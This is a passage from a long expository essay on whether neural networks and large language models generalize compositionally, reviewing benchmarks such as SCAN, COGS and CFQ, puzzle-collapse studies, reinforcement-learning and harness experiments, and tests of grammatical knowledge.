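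Kim and Linzen tested recurrent networks and transformers, the attention-based design that current language models use. All of them got 96–99% of new sentences of a familiar kind right, but averaged only 16–35% on the gaps. The hedgehog case is *lexical*, because it puts a known word into a known sentence structure. Accuracy was at or near zero on *structural* cases, where the structure itself was new. In training, for example, phrases such as "on the plate" modified only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test included "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. Other test sentences nested clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, while training sentences had at most two levels. Making the transformer five times larger did not raise its overall score.

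In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues devised a way to measure how new the test combinations are. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them, which a network must turn into database queries. They call the rules that generate a question its *atoms*, and combinations of those rules *compounds*. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which has the same atoms in a new compound.

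If pₖ is the share of compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set, the compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9.

D is 0 if the two sets have identical distributions of compounds and 1 if they share no compounds. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. A compound that makes up half of the test set contributes 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set, about 0.34 if it makes up 1%, and 0 if it is absent.

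Keysers and colleagues kept the distribution of atoms almost identical between the training and test sets while raising compound divergence to about 0.7. Three network designs scored 97–99% on a random split but only 15–19% on these splits, even with about 96,000 training questions. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, far more than differences in length did.

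### What later work overturned

Ordinary training habits caused some of the failures that had made it reasonable, by 2020, to conclude that standard networks composed badly. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% without adding symbolic machinery. Kim and Linzen had followed the common practice of stopping training when performance on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improved, which happened early, while accuracy on unfamiliar kinds was still rising. Removing the early stop from the original program alone raised accuracy to 65%.

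Csordás and colleagues also changed how the network encodes a word's position, from its place in the sequence to its distance from other words. When the training set included sequences of up to 26 actions, one such network scored 100% on longer SCAN sequences. With the original limit of 22, the best score was still 20%. They explain that, at that limit, 80% of the test set consists of compositions that never appear in training. The change mostly kept the network from stopping at the wrong place, but did not enable it to handle those missing compositions.

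COGS scores can understate or overstate how well a network generalizes. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect performance, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with notation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical cases amount to filling fixed templates. Since 18 of the 21 kinds of gap are lexical, a network could score 86% while failing every structural case. The improvement to 81% could therefore have come without any progress on structure.

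CFQ remained difficult for longer. *-CFQ* (2020) found that compositional generalization was hard at every training size, though more data kept helping. Starting from a pretrained model changes the scores considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which then averaged 79–84% on the hardest CFQ splits but still only 12–23% on SCAN's longer sequences.

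### Training a network to compose

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*), got much better results by changing the training tasks, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar, instead of on a single language. Each puzzle has 14 worked examples and up to ten new instructions to carry out. Word meanings change from one puzzle to the next, so the network can do well only by inferring them from the examples and combining them, rather than by memorizing them. For the final test, the researchers froze the network's parameters and used a grammar they had kept out of training.

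They gave the same test to 25 people. Each made-up word stood for either a coloured circle or an operation. If "dax" is red and "lug" is blue, then "dax fep" is three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" is a blue circle followed by a red one, because "kiki" reverses the order. The participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated every word into one circle, as if "fep" were also a colour.

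These figures qualify Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise. People were mostly systematic, but they made many errors, even though the examples stayed on screen and the researchers had excluded participants who failed attention checks.

The best of ten trained networks solved every item when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it was right 82.4% of the time. That is close to the human figure largely because the researchers had replaced about 20% of the correct answers in training with human-like mistakes. More importantly, the network could apply a grammar it had never trained on. A transformer of the same design that trained only on the test's 14 examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

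A version of the method also reached 99.78% accuracy on the "jump" problem in SCAN, compared with 0.73% for the same kind of transformer without it. The error rate on the lexical cases in COGS fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences and the three structural cases in COGS.

### Scale and coverage of the training data

It is also possible that ordinary training is enough if there is more of it. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks and have no special provision for composition. The networks learned families of tasks, each made by combining a few modules from a larger stock. In the main experiments, a module k is a grid of numbers Θₖ, and a task is the function

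f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx).

Here x is a list of input numbers, zₖ sets how strongly module k contributes, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final step shared by all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and must produce f(x). There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32, so the number of tasks soon becomes too large to cover one by one.

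Performance on unseen combinations improved with the number of training tasks and the size of the network. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' outputs accounted for 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for six ways of describing the task, including verbal instructions and worked examples. The number of training tasks needed for good performance grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

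Redhardt and colleagues suggest an explanation. They proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error ε using a number of neurons proportional to 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules. Memorizing the tasks separately would require exponentially many neurons, so as the family grows, combining modules takes far fewer neurons than memorizing. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this solution, but in the experiments training often did.

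The results depend on the training data in two main ways. Every module has to occur in training, and performance drops if some occur only rarely. The modules also must not fall into isolated groups. If modules 1 to 8 occur only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, several different sets of modules would fit the training data perfectly but give different answers for tasks that mix the two groups. No learner could tell from the data which set was right. The "jump" split in SCAN has a similar flaw, because "jump" never occurs in training with any of the words it has to combine with later. People learn a new verb easily in that situation, but they already know thousands of other verbs.

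Other experiments also suggest that variety matters. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned a third of the possible commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They succeeded on 85.1% of the remaining commands when there were 180 combinations, but only 29% when there were 48. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so this comparison cannot separate variety from quantity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately in vision models and found that generalization depended on the diversity of the data, and that scale alone was not enough.

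These results all come from data that researchers constructed. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which modules underlie real-world data, so nobody can check whether a training set covers them. Their result makes it plausible that a large and varied body of text could teach a network to compose, but doesn't show that any existing body of text does.

### Whether the network has been given the answer

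A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply, with some justification, that a network trained on 100,000 composition puzzles has been taught the skill being tested. Lake and Baroni say that their network's systematicity comes from its training data rather than its design, and that the network does not automatically handle forms of generalization it has not practised. For SCAN, their method also shuffles the meanings of the verbs during training. The test was designed so that "jump" would not appear in combinations during training, but with this method it does, usually with another verb's meaning.

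The reply is strongest as a point about explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are systematic, and a design that becomes systematic only with certain training cannot explain this unless the explanation includes the training. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may improve their compositional skills through practice, but admit that their procedure does not realistically represent childhood.

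The reply is weak as a claim about what networks can do, because a network that has learned to compose can compose however it learned, and developers can supply the practice. The networks in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments needed only enough varied examples built from recombinable parts, without puzzles whose meanings changed.

Those networks also bear on the charge that they merely implement symbols. A linear formula could recover which modules a task used from a network's internal activity when the network generalized well. The formula did worse when the network generalized badly, even if the network had been given the list of modules directly. The networks that generalized well therefore seem to represent a task's parts. Recovering this information doesn't show that it takes the form of separate symbols that rules operate on, but these networks handle new combinations either way.

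Failures on length and structure support premise 3 better. A network that learns two levels of nesting but fails at three has not learned a repeatable rule like the one for "thinks that" in the toy grammar. Human memory has limits too, but Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people understand three to five levels, where their networks almost always failed. When the correct answer was longer than the examples given in the puzzle, Lake and Baroni's puzzle-trained network got it right 77.8% of the time. But its training puzzles had required the same kind of extension, and it failed completely on the longer sequences in SCAN, for which it had no such practice.

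## Composition in large language models

Combination leakage makes large language models harder to test than small networks trained from scratch. When a large model answers an unusual question correctly, it may have combined familiar skills in a new way, or its training text may have contained the same combination.

Researchers work around this contamination problem in several ways. Some invent rules that no existing text describes. Others give operations meaningless names, so that the model cannot recall from other text what they do. Many also train a model on shallow combinations and test it on deeper ones.

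Xu and colleagues invented a rule that turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string controls four cells of the grid and has two possible letters, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strings. The model receives all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a program that reproduces them. A program that captures the rule needs a table of only eight entries, one for each letter, which has size 40 on the researchers' measure. A program that lists the examples has size 320.

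When each letter controlled one row of the grid, the programs by OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 47 in size, close to the minimum. When each letter controlled four cells scattered at random, they averaged 318 with almost no errors, so the model had mostly copied the examples. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines compactness and correctness, the best of eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 96 on rows and 10 on scattered cells. The two rules are equally compositional, but the models could find the rule when the layout was natural and did not search for it cell by cell when it wasn't.

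### Failures on long problems

Multiplication is a convenient test of depth because larger numbers require more steps but the same rules. The school method takes nine single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, a logic puzzle and a dynamic-programming problem. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell steeply as problems grew. Dziri and colleagues took this as evidence of basic limits on how transformers compose.

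*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks one at a time from one peg to another, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

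On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they neared the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, made no meaningful difference.

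Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models' answers to these puzzles were counted as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same objection. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

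Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 or 13 disks at most. But the models failed well below that size, as Lawsen acknowledged. He explained those failures by saying that models cut long lists short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This does not fit well with the revised study, in which the first failure on the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255.

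Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models wrote such programs with very high accuracy, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are probably in the training data. They may be right, but the test still shows that a model can state a correct general procedure and fail to carry it out step by step.

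### Small errors over many steps

A small, steady error rate would also produce a sudden collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of completing L moves without error is p^L. Each extra disk roughly doubles L.

| Disks | Moves | Flawless solutions if 99% of moves are right | Flawless solutions if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
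| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if the models used genuine algorithmic reasoning and collapse if they matched patterns, so they concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics. But they also give the formula p^L for solving the Tower of Hanoi, where p is the chance of getting each move right and L is the number of moves, and it predicts a collapse even for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips.

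Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this explanation further. They propose that a model's attention slightly misweights the tokens it should use, and that these small errors add up over a long task until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. If q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model would be nearly flawless on short tasks and mostly wrong on long ones without any change in its method.

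Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. It does show that the decline is regular enough to be explained without a breakdown of reasoning.

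If the errors are mostly random slips, asking the model the same question several times should correct them, whereas a model with the wrong rule would keep repeating its mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) supports the first explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. It describes a system that gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate language model call, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system made over a million moves without a mistake.

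Voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, there is only one competing wrong answer, and an answer wins once it leads by four votes. The wrong answer then wins about once in 100 million steps, so a run of a million steps has about a 99% chance of being flawless.

Random slips do not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Lawsen notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many options. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot separate them.

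OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that Utsho and colleagues tested, so the exact points of collapse are out of date, but the underlying weakness probably remains. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) still described language models as unreliable at solving unseen problems by combining familiar ones, even though they can solve superhuman tasks. The test *Humanity's First Exam* found in the same month that current models are also less accurate when they must answer an easy question correctly every time it is repeated.

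### Prompts and rewards that teach composition

Changing the prompt was enough to overcome SCAN's hardest split. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced *least-to-most prompting*, in which a model breaks a command into simpler parts and then translates them in order, using its earlier answers. With 14 worked examples, an OpenAI model got at least 99% of the split's longer sequences right, compared with 16% when it was prompted only to reason step by step. A follow-up study adapted the method to CFQ and set a new record with 1% of the usual training data. But the worked examples showed the model how to break commands up, and SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

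Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that alter strings of letters, with names such as func_16. One function deletes repeated neighbours, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts each character in angle quotes. Deleting repeats first and then adding quotes turns "aab" into «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because the quotes separate the two a's. A model therefore has to keep track of which function applies to the result of the other.

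An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned all 25 functions one at a time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on pairs drawn from one group of functions, rewarding it only if the final string was correct, and tested it on combinations from the other group.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
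| Imitation of correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that had practised pairs by reinforcement learning also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. It had never practised combining any of the tested functions, and their names were useless as clues, so stored answers cannot explain its success. Accuracy still fell quickly as problems combined more functions. A model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time, whatever the input, would solve 73% of problems with three functions.

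The kinds of errors the model made also changed. Before this training, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored how the functions were combined, for instance by working out only one of them. Afterward, none did, and 55% of its answers followed the right structure but got one function wrong. Another language model classified these answers, so the percentages are less certain than the accuracy scores.

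The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems, while one that had also practised combining string functions solved 35%. A model with the string practice but without the basics failed completely, so knowing how to combine skills does not make up for lacking the basic ones.

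Countdown also lets researchers separate composition from length. Each solution is a tree of smaller calculations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models succeeded on tree shapes they had not seen in training. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), even when the depth was the same.

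### When reinforcement learning helps

Practising skills separately usually doesn't teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills. Training on combined problems can also help models solve longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made by linking two others raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

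Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills without examples of how to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned to solve individual problems in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the models had already imitated some solutions to chains of two, whereas Yuan and colleagues found improvement without such examples. One possible reason for the difference is that a model must sometimes succeed before rewards can reinforce anything. Yuan's model could solve some pairs from the start, while chains of three or more may have been too hard for a model that had never seen a chain.

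A related objection is that reinforcement learning creates no new ability and only makes a model choose its better answers more often. If so, the original model should catch up given many attempts. Fu and Liu found roughly this pattern on the older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's accuracy on SCAN's longer sequences from 12% to between 18% and 23%, and on COGS from 81% to 84% at best. The gain was mainly in the model's first choice, and models trained by imitation did about as well with many attempts. A simple reward for correct answers worked about as well as one that gave credit for correct parts and structure.

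Yuan and colleagues found the same on easy problems and the opposite on hard ones. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with a thousand. They suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because the original models could already solve the test problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide further evidence of this effect in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a transformer only on known chains of symbol replacements, so the test problems could not have leaked into its pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

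The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the model already has those skills and its training rewards combining them. It is less clear how far this extends beyond artificial tasks. Chen, Qin and colleagues (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that models solved more mathematical problems when the prompt broke a problem into smaller questions. They infer that the models had the necessary knowledge but often failed to combine it.

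### Programs that organize a model's calls

A *harness* is a program that controls what a language model receives as input and what happens to its output. In many agents, the harness adds every action and result to one growing text, which the model reads before each step. On a long task, this text soon looks unlike anything in the model's training data.

Zhang and colleagues studied a different arrangement, called a Recursive Language Model. The harness keeps the long material in a separate programming environment, and the model writes code that cuts it into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of the model and combines the answers. To count the spam in 100,000 messages, for example, the model could write a loop that sends small batches out for labelling and adds up the results. Each call then receives a short, familiar problem, even if the whole task is new.

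They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. One task grew from at most 64,000 tokens in training to between 2 and 4 million in testing. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks but did much worse on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its scores on long tasks stayed close to its training scores. The method also carried over to new subjects, for instance from matching pieces of writing by style to matching mathematical problems.

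Transfer was weaker when the new tasks called for a different way of dividing the work. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score by 7 points for the 30-billion-parameter model, but by only 2.4 points for a stronger one. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine separate examples from each benchmark, work out a suitable strategy and build artificial practice tasks around it. Training on these tasks raised the stronger model's average from 46.1 to 58.5. This result is useful for developers but is weaker evidence of spontaneous composition, because another model chose the strategies to suit the benchmarks.

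Their last experiment tested how much worse a model does when it has to combine tasks it already does well. They selected 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them at random into chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't interfere with one another, the model should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed 55%. When they gave the model a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system, it completed only 47%. When they trained it to do so, it completed 77.5%.

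### Rules, noisy rules or stored fragments

These results fit three accounts of what happens inside a language model. It may apply real rules, which work for any input. It may apply approximate rules, which work well on short problems but accumulate errors as problems get deeper. Or it may piece together stored fragments of similar problems from its training data.

The same explanation need not hold for every task. Stored fragments could explain why models did well on the Tower of Hanoi and badly on River Crossing, and why they found Xu's rule only when the layout was simple. But stored fragments cannot explain success on combinations of invented functions, or Abdulsalam's results with fully known training data. Approximate rules fit those successes and also the steady decline in performance with depth. If models use approximate rules, shorter steps and repeated votes should help, and they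 do. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the program is a rule in the full sense, even if the model itself has only approximate ones.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) adds a further kind of evidence by comparing models' answers about phrases with the information in their internal activity. What follows from a phrase depends on how its words combine. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Similarly, a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

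The twelve models, which had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, gave erratic answers. When asked whether the phrase implies the noun, a Llama 2 model scored 78 out of 100 before it was tuned to follow instructions and 18 afterward. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Yet a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the models' internal activity better than chance, and its accuracy varied little with model size or tuning. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably represent how the words combine but do not reliably use this information in their answers.

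The low scores may be weaker evidence about composition than they seem. On the red-car questions, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get on an evenly divided set by giving the same answer every time. Those models may have misunderstood the task or favoured one answer. The internal evidence is also limited, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may not use the information a classifier can extract from it to produce its answer. The models were small and old by late 2026. The study is best taken as a warning that a model may answer wrongly even when it has the ability being tested.

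### Whether paper and programs count

Shojaee and colleagues did not let models use tools, and they compare this rule to one in a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. A correct answer from software would not show that.

People need paper for long multiplication, but nobody concludes that they lack the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, under Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, a speaker who loses track of a deeply nested sentence can still know the grammar. Written steps matter even more to a transformer, because it does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that writing intermediate steps increases the range of functions a transformer can compute. It would be inconsistent to attribute human slips to limited memory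 but treat a model's slips as proof that it has no rule.

The comparison with people working on paper doesn't excuse every failure. The reasoning models Apple tested could write out their work in up to 64,000 tokens, and they still failed on an 11-move puzzle. People also understand new sentences of ordinary length without writing anything down. If a model needed a harness to tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", its use of language would really differ from ours, but the experiments with long puzzles don't show that models need one for this.

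It also matters whether the researchers or the model divides the problem. In the million-step experiment, researchers divided it into single moves, so we can infer little from the experiment's success about whether the model could have found that division. In Zhang's harness, the model learned from rewards to write the code that divides the work, which is much closer to a person deciding to make a list.

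A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could take the harness as confirmation of their view, since its code consists of explicit symbols and rules, but the model that learned to nest string functions had no such code. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Thomas Griffiths, Brenden Lake and colleagues argue that neural networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. These abilities were among the best reasons for thinking that human minds work with symbols, and the paper concludes that they no longer show that a mind is symbolic. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues still see a role for symbols in describing the problems that minds have to solve, partly because networks learn from data produced by symbolic systems, such as natural and programming languages. Lake had himself been one of the two researchers who used SCAN in 2017 to show how badly networks composed.

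The assessment of premise 3 depends on whether "language model" means the network alone or the network with its notes, tools and harness. The network alone composes imperfectly, and does worse as problems get deeper. The larger system, which is what developers sell, can make up for much of this. Zhang and colleagues note that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already let models call tools and other copies of themselves from within code.

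## Whether language models know grammar

A model can fail at long puzzles and still know the grammar of ordinary sentences. Chomsky and his followers regard grammar as the core of the human language faculty, so evidence that models lack it would considerably support premise 3. Models count as knowing grammar here however much text they were trained on, which for most is far more than a child hears.

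Researchers have three ways to test whether a language model knows grammar. They can compare the probabilities the model gives to different sentences, look for grammatical structure inside the network and alter it, or ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Comparing probabilities

A sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. That is about 64 times the 2⁻⁵⁵ it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical but has rarer words.

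A *minimal pair* avoids this problem. It consists of two sentences that differ in one feature, and only one of the sentences is grammatical. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Futrell and Mahowald report a test of this kind on GPT-2. The model gave the correct verb a higher probability in all cases with plural subjects and in 79% of cases with singular subjects. People produce the right verb in such sentences 85% of the time.

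Some constructions require more than one comparison. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses sets of four sentences like these, shortened here:

| | Object present | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| With "that" | I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests. | \*I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests. |
| With "what" | \*I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests. | I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests. |

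The asterisks mark the ungrammatical sentences. "What" already stands for the thing grabbed, so the object's usual place must stay empty. The test uses *surprisal*, −log p, which is higher for less expected words. A model passes a set if "the food" has higher surprisal after "what" than after "that", and the words following the missing object have higher surprisal after "that" than after "what". A model with a 50% chance of getting each comparison right would pass about a quarter of the sets.

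*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) reports that researchers have also applied minimal pairs to words such as "any", which usually need a negative context, and to the objects that particular verbs take. BLiMP, released in 2020, is a benchmark of English minimal pairs. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, does fairly well on some of BLiMP's subsets, though not as well as a neural network. A high score on those subsets may therefore reflect familiarity with word sequences rather than knowledge of grammar.

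Ahuja and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a 2025 experiment that Futrell and Mahowald describe. They trained networks on English-like text in which every subject stood right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". In such text, a verb that agrees with its subject also agrees with the nearest noun before it, so either rule fits equally well. The networks still preferred "is" to "are" in the second sentence, as people do.

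### Looking inside the network

Minimal pairs show what a model prefers but not how it arrives at the preference. In *probing*, researchers try to recover grammatical information from the network's internal activity. Take "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". "Cabinet" stands right before "are", but in a common analysis it is two steps away in the sentence's structure, because it depends on "keys", which is the subject of "are". "Keys" is four words away but only one step. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe in 2019 that looks for such distances with the formula

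d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the network, and B is a grid of numbers that the researchers adjust until d matches the number of steps between words. If the same B also gives the right distances for new sentences, the network's activity contains their tree structure in a fairly simple form. Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* cites research that found trees much like those human annotators draw, and evidence that models generalize better the more tree-like their processing is.

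A probe can recover information that the network never uses, which was also a weakness of the study of phrases such as "alleged thief". Researchers can check whether the network uses the information by changing its internal activity and observing the output. For example, if they find the pattern that distinguishes singular from plural subjects, they could make the activity for "keys" look singular without changing the text. If the model then prefers "is", the pattern helps to determine the verb.

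In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite probes and interventions of this kind as evidence that models represent hierarchical structure, in forms that partly carry over between languages. They concede that a model's implicit analysis of a sentence can be wrong and that models do not always generalize as people do.

### The dispute over prompting

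Asking a model directly gave much worse results at first. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested three OpenAI models: two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers gave each model 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

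The models answered 57% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they answered yes to 75% of them. Davinci3 answered yes to 89%, so it was right on about 95% of the grammatical sentences but only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones.

The answers were also unstable. Over ten repetitions of a question, a model gave its less common answer 1.84 times on average, and repetition did not generally make it more accurate. The 80 people who took the same test did far better on ungrammatical sentences, and they improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues argue that the models' instability is especially significant because a model does not get tired or distracted. They conclude that researchers should reconsider the belief that models have human-like competence.

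Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned the same sentences into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. The models got all or nearly all of the pairs right, except those testing centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. People scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The models' probabilities also predicted people's judgments. People tended to accept a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

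Hu and colleagues also found that people in the original comparison had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. Some apparent human errors may reflect real differences between speakers. For example, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical.

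Davinci3 still performed near chance with the new instructions, although its probabilities closely tracked human judgements. It had evidently learned distinctions that its answers to explicit questions did not reflect. Such questions test a model's understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct" as well as its knowledge of the grammar. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise holds that the minimal-pair results strongly qualify Dentella's.

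*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) argues that Hu and colleagues overestimated the models by applying different standards to them and to people. This is a reasonable objection to the minimal pairs, because ranking two sentences is easier than deciding whether a single sentence is grammatical. But it doesn't affect the result for GPT-4, which answered the same question as the people.

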